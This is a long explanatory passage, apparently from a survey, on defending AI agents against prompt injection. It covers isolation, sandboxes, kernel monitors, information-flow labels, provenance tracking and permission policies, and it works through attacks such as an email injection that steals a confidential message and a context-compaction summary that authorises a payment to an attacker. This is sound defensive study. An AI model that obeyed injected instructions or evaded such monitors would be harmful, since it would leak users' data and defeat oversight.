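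Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request, whether the user is malicious or has pasted in something a stranger wrote. The software removes the request from the model's context once it is no longer needed. For example, when a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote, a model turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the request, including any instruction to offer a huge discount, before the model writes the quote from the query's results.

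An injection can survive if the first step copies it into something that the later step reads. In the medical chatbot, the model's summary of the symptoms might retain a patient's text, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing the summary with a form that has no free-text fields. Context minimisation does not remove hostile text from the query's results, and an agent that uses it cannot produce a reply that depends on details the query left out.

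### Where isolation becomes expensive

Most of these designs work well when the agent can know what to do before it reads anything. Costa and colleagues make this condition precise. They define a task as a user's request, a set of tools, and a set *D* of possible states of the data that the tools can reach, such as every mailbox the agent might encounter. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task, where an action is a tool call or the final reply. The task is data-independent if

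⋂<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence completes the task in every possible state. Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

Project X is data-independent because the same sequence of actions (search, summarise, send) is correct however many relevant emails the mailbox holds and whatever news they contain. The definition gives this result only if "send the contents of `summary`" counts as the same action whatever the summary contains, as it does in Costa and colleagues' examples.

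Suppose the user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A correct sequence must create an event if there is a request and must not create one otherwise. No single sequence works in both cases, so the task is data-dependent.

In a data-independent task, the planner can choose every call correctly without any information from untrusted content. Hiding that content from the planner adds some steps and may lead to mistakes in handling variables. In a data-dependent task, the planner needs some information from the content, and an attacker may have written it. The designer must either give up the task or let some information through.

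Costa and colleagues let as little untrusted content as possible reach the planner. For the meeting task, the quarantined model first answers whether any email requests a meeting. The software restricts the model's output to a yes or a no, which leaves no room for an injected instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. An attacker can still cause a false yes and invent the details, but cannot make the planner do anything except create an event.

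They also suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. A choice among three options conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, but the amount of information is a poor guide to the danger. An attacker who controls the answer can pick any option, and forwarding an email is what the attacker in Project X wanted. Such a list is safe only if an attacker could choose any item on it without doing harm.

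Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents in four simulated settings:

| Setting | Data-independent, no model has to read the content | Data-independent, a quarantined model reads it | Data-dependent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

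Isolation should therefore make agents only slightly less useful in office work and travel, provided that the planner is good at using variables. The loss should be much greater in banking, where many tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A yes-or-no answer doesn't help with those tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that the dual-model pattern has no solution for tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data, because the planner would have to read the data to know what to do.

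Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that fixed plans work less well for real tasks than AgentDojo suggests. They report that only six of AgentDojo's tasks require an agent to revise its plan or permissions. That is far fewer than the number of data-dependent tasks in the table, probably because a planner can often include a condition in the original plan for a known possibility, such as a meeting request.

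An agent with a fixed plan cannot adapt to results that nobody foresaw. For example, an agent may ask a billing service for last week's sales and learn that the service has moved to a new address. If its plan is fixed, it repeats the failed request instead of looking up the new documentation. Similarly, an agent that repairs software has to read each error message before it can decide what to try next. Conditions in the plan cannot cover every such case, and an attacker who controls the value a condition tests can choose which branch the agent takes.

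Xiang and colleagues conclude that information must flow back to the planner, but in a restricted form. Suppose a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its website. A model could write a small checking program that accepts only a number, and only from the revenue cell of the right table. Any instructions elsewhere on the page would never reach the agent, although a hostile page could still put a false number in the cell. Their position paper proposes this approach but does not test it.

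An agent may also be able to complete a data-dependent task by asking the user at each doubtful point, but it then works less independently. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore proposes measuring a defence's effect on the agent's autonomy as well as on the number of tasks it completes.

### Separate memory for each sub-task

An ordinary agent keeps every tool result in its history, so it rereads any injected instructions each time it chooses a step. Operating systems solved a similar problem by running each program as a process with its own memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate attempt at an equivalent in the existing agents it examined. Some agents shorten their history when it grows too long, but any isolation that results is accidental. The paper suggests giving each tool call its own context, containing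 only the data that the call needs.

In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent specifies the information it needs before each tool call, such as a list of colleagues' names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent receives this specification and the tool's raw output, but not the user's request or the main agent's history. The worker extracts and returns the requested fields, and the main agent never sees the rest of the output.

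Wen and colleagues' measurements on an undefended agent suggest why this might help. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injection arrived in the first result, 15% in the second and 6% in the third. They attribute the difference to rereading. But a late injection also leaves the attacker fewer steps to hijack, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

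With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, isolating the workers reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.66% to 2.19%. The full system reduced it to 0.78% by adding a model that approves or rejects the workers' riskier tool calls and another that deletes instructions from suspicious text.

These rates are low, but the design has gaps that the dual-model pattern closes. The main agent reads the returned fields, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a name field could contain "Alice" followed by an instruction. They say the returned values are validated against the declared fields, but the check they specify only confirms that the answer is valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data), so an answer with extra fields would pass.

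The workers can also call tools after reading untrusted content, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle would forbid for any consequential action. The model that approves those calls never reads raw tool output, but it reads the calls' arguments, and a hijacked worker can write the attacker's words into them. The advantage over a fixed plan is that the agent can work out its steps as it goes.

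### Sandboxes and checks in the kernel

The designs described so far control which text reaches which model. A developer can also isolate execution by limiting what the agent's programs can do to the computer and the network, regardless of what text the model has read. This matters most for coding agents, which run commands and install software.

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple's macOS, distinguishes several kinds by how much the program shares with the rest of the machine. Containers share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and the network. A language runtime, such as Java's, confines code within a single program. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which puts another barrier between a hijacked agent and the user's files. *Sandlock* (2026)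 describes a Linux sandbox that shares the machine's kernel. The kernel enforces fixed rules, and a small supervising program handles decisions that depend on what happens while the agent runs.

A sandbox can prevent a hijacked agent from reading passwords outside its project folder, deleting the user's files or contacting a server that is not on an approved list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that sandboxing the code a database agent runs would not make the agent less useful. However, *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend replacing general tools with narrower ones. For example, the standard `find` command can execute other programs on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should have a tool that only searches.

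Sandboxes are much less useful when an agent misuses something it needs. The database agent can still reveal private records in its answers and charts. A hijacked coding agent can write a malicious web request into the program it is building, and the request will run when the user starts that program outside the sandbox. Similarly, in Project X, a sandbox that lets the agent reach the mail service to send the summary also lets it send the stolen email.

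Some newer systems check individual operations against the user's request. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, placed a monitor in the Linux kernel. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file or network connection, so an attacker cannot avoid the monitor by rewording an injection.

1. When the user submits a request, a language model that sees only the request lists the files and servers it names. Ordinary software discards any that do not appear in the user's own words.
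2. The agent starts work. The monitor pauses any attempt to send data over the network, change files outside the working folder or delete files that existed before the session.
3. Ordinary software compares each paused operation with the list and with the deployment's standing permissions. If that doesn't settle the matter, a second language model judges whether the operation fits the request.
4. If the monitor rejects the operation, it ends only the process responsible, so the agent can try another way to complete the task.

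The monitor also tracks sensitive data. For example, once a process has read a password file, it must pass a further check before it can send data to a server that is normally approved.

Kashyap and colleagues tested the monitor on several agents, and the one running GPT-5.1 was the easiest to hijack. Without the monitor, every attack in the six groups below succeeded against that agent. Each group had 15 attacks, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

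| Where the injection was, and its aim | Attack success rate with the monitor |
|---|---:|
| Documentation, to run the attacker's commands | 0% |
| Software build logs, to leak internal diagnostics | 0% |
| Operating instructions, to reveal credentials | 26.7% |
| Web page, to send out information | 53.3% |
| Local file, to gain unauthorised file access | 53.3% |
| Search results, to redirect information | 80.0% |

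The monitor did best when the attack required an unusual operation, such as starting an unexpected program. Attacks through web pages, files and search results used the same operations as normal work, so the second language model more often had to decide. That model's input can include file names and command arguments written by an attacker, so part of this system-level defence still depends on a model resisting manipulation.

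Kashyap and colleagues' guarantees exclude attacks that use only authorised operations, such as writing false information into a file that the user asked the agent to edit. The theft in Project X could also fall outside these guarantees, because the monitor authorises network traffic by its destination. Both the summary and the stolen email go to the user's mail server, which then sends them to different people.

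## Tracking where data came from

A monitor that checks only destinations can't distinguish the Project X summary from the stolen email, because both go to the same mail server. It would also have to check whether an outsider could have influenced the message and who is allowed to read it. Information-flow control tracks both with labels that stay attached to data as programs copy, combine and rewrite it. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976, and web browsers use related techniques to stop private data from leaking.

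Microsoft's *Information-flow control* sets out three steps for agents. The software labels data as it arrives, computes a label for anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which follows these steps. Its checks are deterministic, so the same labels and rules always give the same answer, however an attacker words an email.

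### Two labels and the rule for combining them

Every piece of data in FIDES carries two labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality label can be a simple choice between public and secret, but the more useful version is a set of people who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, it computes the new labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

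(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

When data from two sources is combined, the result is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who could read both sources may read it. For example, if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

Joining labels never makes data more trusted or more widely readable. Loosening a label takes a deliberate step, such as endorsement, in which a person vouches for the data.

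Conventional tracking tools follow a value through a program's memory, but a language model's answer could depend on any part of its prompt. FIDES therefore gives the answer the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. As a result, one untrusted email in the agent's history makes every later decision untrusted, even those unrelated to the email. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive but more complex method by Siddiqui and others, which finds a smaller set of messages that gives a comparable answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone so that it can carry a less restrictive label.

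### Two policies

A policy turns labels into decisions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, from the same Microsoft group, names two policies that its authors consider sufficient for most practical cases:

- **Trusted action** allows a call only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context, meaning that everything its model had read carried the label T. The policy can also require particular arguments to be trusted.
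- **Permitted flow** allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient belongs to the data's set of permitted readers.

Trusted action stops an outsider from steering the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from carelessly disclosing information itself. In a Microsoft example with no attacker, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't authorised to see them. If the agent writes a reply after reading both emails, the reply's reader set is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so permitted flow prevents the agent from sending it to Marco without asking.

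Permitted flow has the opposite gap. An injection could still make the agent delete emails, which sends nothing to anyone, or send a misleading message to people entitled to read it.

FIDES therefore assigns policies tool by tool. In Costa and colleagues' tests, deleting an email or transferring money had to satisfy trusted action, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both policies. Sending an email had to satisfy only one, because users sometimes decide to share confidential data with someone new, and if the context is trusted, no outsider can have prompted that decision. However, the either-or rule would let the agent send Marco the figures if Priya's and Marco's emails both carried the label T.

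### The labels in Project X

Suppose the mailbox holds three relevant emails. The first is a progress report that a colleague sent to the user and the manager. It is labeled T because the company's mail system has authenticated the colleague. The second is the planted email, which the attacker sent to the user and the manager, and it is labeled U. The third is the one the attacker wants, the top email in the mailbox, a confidential message from human resources to the user. As in Costa and colleagues' tests, the software treats each email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers.

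If the planner's model reads the emails directly, the context's label changes as follows:

| What the model has read | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | T | Anyone |
| Then the colleague's report | T | User, colleague, manager |
| Then the planted email | U | User, manager |
| Then the confidential message, if the model obeys the attacker | U | User |

Before each attempt to send mail, the software compares these labels with the policies:

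| Attempted call | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to the manager after reading the planted email | Blocked | Allowed |
| Send the confidential message to the outsider | Blocked | Blocked |

Trusted action is the stricter policy here. It blocks the theft, but it also blocks the summary, because the agent decided to send the summary after reading an outsider's text. Permitted flow allows the summary because the manager could already read everything in the context, and it blocks the theft because the outsider could not. FIDES allows an email that satisfies either policy, so it allows only the summary.

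This result depends on whom the attacker wrote to. If the planted email had gone to the user alone, its reader set would be {attacker, user}, and the context's reader set would shrink to {user} as soon as the model read it. Permitted flow would then block the summary too, so a stranger could stop the user's work with a single email, even if the model ignored the instruction inside.

A message can also leak data after reaching a permitted reader, if that person opens an injected link with private text in its address. The version of permitted flow that Costa and colleagues tested therefore also blocks messages that contain untrusted links.

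### Keeping the planner's context trusted

FIDES avoids most of these unnecessary blocks by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. It builds on the dual-model pattern, which stores all tool results in variables whose contents the planner can't see. FIDES hides only data whose label is more restrictive than the context's.

In Project X, suppose that the software labels every email body U, as it did in the tests.

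1. The search returns the emails as records with separate fields. Trustworthy fields, such as a date that the mail system generated, stay visible. The software stores each body in a variable, together with its label, and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the bodies. The software stores the summary in another variable and gives it the join of the context's label and the labels of everything the model read.
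3. The planner asks to send that variable to the manager. The decision and the manager's address carry T, and the message carries U.

The call now passes the trusted action check, which is applied to the decision and the address. The summary reaches the manager even if the attacker wrote only to the user, which would put the manager outside the summary's reader set. The either-or rule allows this because it treats the decision as the user's own choice to share. It would also allow a summary that repeated something the manager wasn't supposed to know.

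Field-level labels can also let an agent finish a task that seems to need untrusted text. In one test from the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent must change a bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject lines, which an attacker could write, but left amounts and dates visible. The planner judged one transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without leaving a trusted context. Costa and colleagues consider this success lucky, since the planner should have read the subject line before deciding.

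When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can reveal the full contents. The context then takes on the variable's label, so the planner can no longer use any tool that requires a trusted context. Alternatively, as in the meeting-request task, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. The software enforces the answer's format through constrained decoding, which rules out any token that would break the format as the model generates the answer.

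FIDES can record this restriction in the label. It ranks types of data by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

Joining two yes-or-no type labels gives another yes-or-no label, although two answers carry twice as much information as one. A long series of answers could therefore convey much more than the label indicates, unless a policy also limits the number of questions. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests, in which FIDES stopped every injection that violated its policies.

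### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. To define it, they divide stored data into public and secret parts. Two data stores *d*₁ and *d*₂ are equivalent to an outside observer, written *d*₁ =<sub>L</sub> *d*₂, if their public parts are identical. Let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of the particular calls an agent made during a run. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every possible run,

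*d*₁ =<sub>L</sub> *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*₂).

The test is to rerun exactly the same calls the agent made, but with different secrets. The public results must not change. A run that copies the confidential email into a message to the attacker fails, because a different email would produce a different message.

The definition keeps the sequence of calls fixed, so it does not cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose an agent visits a public web page only if a secret report says that Project X is late. The page's address contains no secret, and every replay of the visit looks the same, but the page's owner can infer from the visit that the project is late. This kind of leak is called an implicit flow. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent it, but Costa and colleagues judge it too restrictive, because an agent that had read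 anything secret could then hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or network packet size.

FIDES doesn't prevent attacks that only change what the agent tells its user. For example, one injection in AgentDojo tries to make the agent recommend a particular destination in its reply. The recommendation does carry the label U, for untrusted, which an interface could display as a warning.

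### Who writes the first label

The guarantee holds only if the initial labels are right, because the join rule passes labels from step to step but can't correct a wrong one. Narisetty and colleagues argue that every scheme of this kind depends on whatever assigns the first label, and they found that all the systems they surveyed under-specified how this is done.

Even a simple labelling rule can be wrong. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. For integrity, they labelled a field untrusted in their tests if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gives a clean test of the enforcement, but a company doesn't know which fields future attackers will use.

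Microsoft and GitHub added labels to GitHub's tools that mark files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. These are sensible defaults, but a developer may copy a stranger's bug report into a private repository, where it would be labeled trusted. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could also relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fooled the detector would get a trusted label for the injection.

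Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, base the first label on security checks that already exist. They trust three kinds of source:

- the user's request and account identity
- content from an authenticated sender whom the user named
- protected records of the user's own actions, such as completed orders

A language model given only trusted input selects which sources may supply each sensitive argument of a tool. Before the tool call runs, ordinary software checks that the argument's value appears in a text from one of those sources. If the user says to follow Alice's email, for example, the software accepts a message whose authenticated sender is Alice and rejects one that merely claims to be from her.

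Authentication proves who sent a message, but not who wrote every line of it. For example, Alice may have pasted a stranger's text into her email. The same problem arises when users paste text into their own requests, because FIDES labels the user's messages as trusted by default. A developer can choose another label, but the software would first have to identify which words the user pasted.

Developers may also forget to label something. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced a version of FIDES for developers. According to Microsoft, this version treats an unlabeled content item as trusted and public, but treats the output of a tool with no declared label as untrusted and public. Narisetty and colleagues state that a forgotten label in FIDES defaults to trusted, which is therefore only partly true of this version.

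The second default is safe for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, permitted flow will treat the salaries as fit for anyone to read. Microsoft's engineers have described a safer approach, in which the software infers missing labels. It marks a tool's results as untrusted if the tool reaches the outside world, and as private if the tool requires a login.

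### Provenance for single arguments

An untrusted web page may reasonably supply the text of an email but shouldn't determine who receives it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a monitor built around this difference. PACT assigns each argument of a tool one of six roles. For example, recipients, web addresses and file paths are targets, while summaries and message bodies are content. Each role has its own rule for where a value may come from. When PACT combines values, it keeps all their origins and the lowest of their trust levels.

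The original FIDES design already allows separate labels for a message and its recipient, although Fan and colleagues present FIDES and other earlier systems as making one decision about a whole call. Their comparison uses their own reimplementation of FIDES. PACT adds a general set of roles and an attempt to assign them automatically.

Roles help PACT complete legitimate tasks, and tracking across steps helps it stop attacks. In controlled tests with perfect knowledge of every value's origin, PACT completed all the legitimate tasks and stopped all the attacks. Without roles, it stopped every attack but completed only 40% of the legitimate tasks. Without tracking across steps, it completed every legitimate task but stopped only 80% of the attacks, because an attacker's value could pass through an intermediate tool and lose the record of its origin.

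Perfect knowledge of an argument's role and a value's provenance is hard to get outside a test. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic methods identified the role correctly 87.1% of the time and the provenance 77.4% of the time. The provenance errors mainly affected tasks that carry text from the web into an email, where the method is most useful. Fan and colleagues also exclude from PACT's scope harmful text inside a permitted message and attacks that make the agent choose a dangerous tool with trusted arguments.

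Tracking is difficult because the model writes the arguments itself, and its output doesn't record where each word came from. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that compares each argument with values the agent has already handled and keeps separate origins for arguments, memory records and output fields. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), if the software can't find an argument's source, it treats the source as hostile.

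Finding the source of a value doesn't always show who chose it. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a summary to the project's lead, and an attacker's email claims that Dana is now the lead. The agent looks up Dana's address in a company directory that outsiders can't edit. A check that only matches values to trusted sources would accept the address, even though the attacker chose the recipient. ROPE's guarantee wouldn't cover this case either, because it applies only to values that come solely from text an attacker can write.

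FIDES cautiously treats everything the planner's model writes after reading the email as untrusted, including Dana's address. A monitor that sees only tool calls and their results can't detect whether the email affected the choice, because any influence would pass through the model's hidden reasoning. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether anyone can track such influence without access to the model's internal workings.

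*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that checks the log of a finished run for signs that untrusted text influenced consequential calls. It first searches the calls' arguments for untrusted text, including paraphrases. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the suspicious source. Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they constructed, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a consequential call. It found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct.

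These figures are good for an investigator's tool, but a system that used them to block calls would miss some attacks and stop some legitimate work. The test for hidden influence also relies on one model to predict what another would have done. NeuroTaint did much better than a baseline that Cai and colleagues call FIDES, but that baseline mainly checks for a path from an untrusted tool to a sensitive one. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a planner that labels each value and keeps untrusted text out of its context.

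An agent can also lose track of where a value came from when it copies that value. It might copy an attacker's address into a draft, then read the draft back and treat the address as part of its own work. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that a value should never gain authority by reappearing. If the user asks the agent to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the report's file name, because the agent needs it for an action the user requested. The same result can't authorise sending a second copy to another address, however often that address reappears. In that system, a language model still judges which actions the user's request supports, and the paper doesn't assume that it judges correctly.

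### Labels that outlast a session

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a label that exists only while the agent is running disappears when the session ends. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that stores a confidential sales forecast. Three days later, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and copies its figures into the report. If the software saved the text without its label, nothing in the second session shows that the figures are confidential. An injected instruction saved without its label could likewise appear in a later session as an ordinary note from the agent's memory.

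NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves it. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that NeuroTaint doesn't protect these labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory store could change them. In *PerMIT* (2026), no operation changes the label of a stored entry. The software can add a trusted copy of an untrusted entry, but only after showing the text to the user and getting confirmation.

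Files need labels too, because a coding agent can write untrusted text to a file with one command and read it back with another. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell that stores the labels in the file system's record of each file. The labels persist between sessions and still apply when a file is opened under a second name. Programs that the user runs outside the agent's sandbox can still alter the labels, so the protection depends on those programs being trustworthy.

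Designers must also decide how much text one label should cover. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares two choices. Labelling a whole session misses nothing, but one excerpt from an untrusted web page makes everything the agent remembers from that session untrusted. Labelling each memory separately keeps most of them usable, but the software must work out which sources contributed to which memory, and an attacker can write text that makes this harder. AgentKernel accepts this risk and relies on separate limits on what the agent's tools can do in case the labels are wrong. A survey, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), treats the choice as an open research problem because models constantly paraphrase and merge what they read.

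### When a summary replaces the conversation

Labels can also disappear within a session. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software often uses a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. The summary mixes the user's words with text from tools and possibly from an attacker. Under the join rule, the summary should take the most restrictive label of anything it covers, which would usually make it untrusted. Microsoft has considered relaxing labels during compaction but has not yet implemented this.

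Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a user message. This is risky because it puts text that a model wrote, and that an attacker may have influenced, in the position reserved for the user's own words.

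The consequences are serious for defences that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues tested one called Progent. With a single fixed policy per session, the agent completed only 12% of later tasks. When they modified Progent to write a new policy for each request, the agent completed 68%.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent refuses the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. The software then compacts the conversation into a summary that lists the refused payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a new policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

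An attack can succeed without any instruction. In another test, the user had said whom to pay, and an attacker's notice gave a different account number as plain information. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, policies based on a leading model's summary accepted the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies based on the user's own words never accepted the attacker's account. The models that wrote the summaries often marked injected instructions as suspicious, but rarely marked false data that way.

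Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. If the system sees only text, with no separate evidence of who wrote it, then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>).

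The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how different the text looks in the two cases. It is 1 if the system can always tell them apart and 0 if it never can. A perfect forgery makes it 0, so the system must accept forged account numbers exactly as often as real ones.

Their remedy restores the missing evidence. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and preserves the message word for word through compaction. The agent still works from the summary, but the model that writes the policy receives only the tagged messages, in full and in order. If a message is missing or altered, the new policy permits nothing. An attacker can stop the agent from acting but can't otherwise influence its permissions. In 40 attacked runs that Fei and colleagues repeated with this protection, no action the attacker wanted went through. The tags can't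 show whether a payment is legitimate when the user says only to use the account number on an invoice. For that, the software needs evidence of who sent the invoice.

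## Permission rules and human approval

A permission rule lists the tool calls that a task needs, and the software refuses all others, whatever text led the model to request them. For example, an agent that only summarises emails never needs to delete one, so the software can refuse every deletion. Unlike provenance labels, permission rules can work without tracking where the agent's data came from.

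### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Permission rules apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in the security principles they published in 1975. Tymshare's compiler violated this principle because it needed to write to only one file in a directory but could write to any file there.

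Security engineers call the component that enforces permissions a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues apply James Anderson's classic requirements for one to agents:

- The monitor checks every action, so nothing can go around it.
- An attacker cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify.

The monitor naturally belongs between the model and the agent's tools. Even there, a monitor that checks only the mail tool misses emails that the agent sends by starting a mail program from the command line. An agent that can edit the file containing its own rules can disable them. People can review a short program that compares a recipient with a list, but nobody can verify a language model's billions of weights in the same way.

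### How Progent checks a call

Progent, the system that Fei and colleagues tested with compacted conversations, is a monitor of this kind. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern of text. When the agent requests a call, ordinary software does the following:

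1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It tests the "allow" rules and runs the call unchanged if one matches.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

Because of the last step, a tool that the author of the policy forgot stays unavailable.

A rule can also specify a fallback, which is what the software does after a refusal. It can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return an error message to the agent. Shi and colleagues use the error message by default. It includes the reason for the refusal, the user's task and an instruction to try something else, so the agent can continue the user's work after an injection is blocked.

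Developers can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code. Users can instead run it as a separate server that relays calls to outside tools, without changing the agent. But calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through the server, so this arrangement may not check every action.

### A rule set for Project X

In plain language, a policy for the Project X request might read:

- Allow a mailbox search if the search text is "Project X".
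- Allow a search of the company directory for the user's manager.
- Allow an email if its only recipient is the manager and it has no attachments.
- Forbid any change to the mailbox's forwarding settings.
- Refuse every other call, tell the agent why, and let it continue.

If the top email that the attacker wants doesn't mention Project X, the agent can't fetch it, because the policy allows only one search. The agent can't send anything to the outsider either. It receives an error message and can still send the summary to the manager. The rule against changing forwarding settings is redundant at first, since no other rule allows such changes, but it would still block them if someone later added an overly broad "allow" rule.

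As with isolation, an injection could still corrupt the summary. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, along with attacks that affect only the agent's text.

The rule about the recipient also needs the manager's actual address. Progent's rules check an argument's value but don't record where it came from, so whoever writes the rule has to get the address from a reliable source.

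### Who writes the rules

People can write rules by hand, but different requests need different rules, and some needs are impossible to predict. Xiang and colleagues give the example of debugging, where nobody knows in advance which files and logs the agent will have to read or change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on hand-written policies being correct and complete, and that writing them is error-prone. For instance, a rule that allows every read-only tool could allow the web-page tool that leaked Alice's account number in Dongol's example.

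People also write broad rules to save time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without approval. Of the users counted, 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom because it can write a Python program to do almost anything. It is unclear from the post whether those two percentages are of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Even if they cover only those who wrote rules, about a quarter of active users had effectively given the agent unrestricted use of the command line.

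Progent can instead have a language model write the rules for each task. At the start, this model sees only the user's request and the list of tools, so text in an email cannot influence it, though it may still misunderstand the request. Writing the rules is harder when the task depends on data the agent has not yet read. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs three more tools. To write the new rules, the model has to read text that an attacker could have written.

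Progent limits the danger in stages. The model first decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the tool's result. If it might, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy. Ordinary software then compares the two policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. The software checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If there is none, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions.

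In the example, adding the three tools is an expansion, and restricting Slack messages to the user's own account is a narrowing. The agent's permissions cannot expand without approval, so if a hostile email then leads the model to try to add a tool for sending mail, the software identifies this as another expansion and the approver can refuse it.

Narrowing a policy can still help an attacker if the old policy was too broad. Suppose the Project X policy initially allows mail to any address, and the planted email gives the attacker's address as the manager's new one. A fooled model could restrict mail to that address. The change would pass the comparison, because the old policy already allowed mail to the attacker. Starting with no permission to send mail avoids this problem, but someone then has to approve adding that permission.

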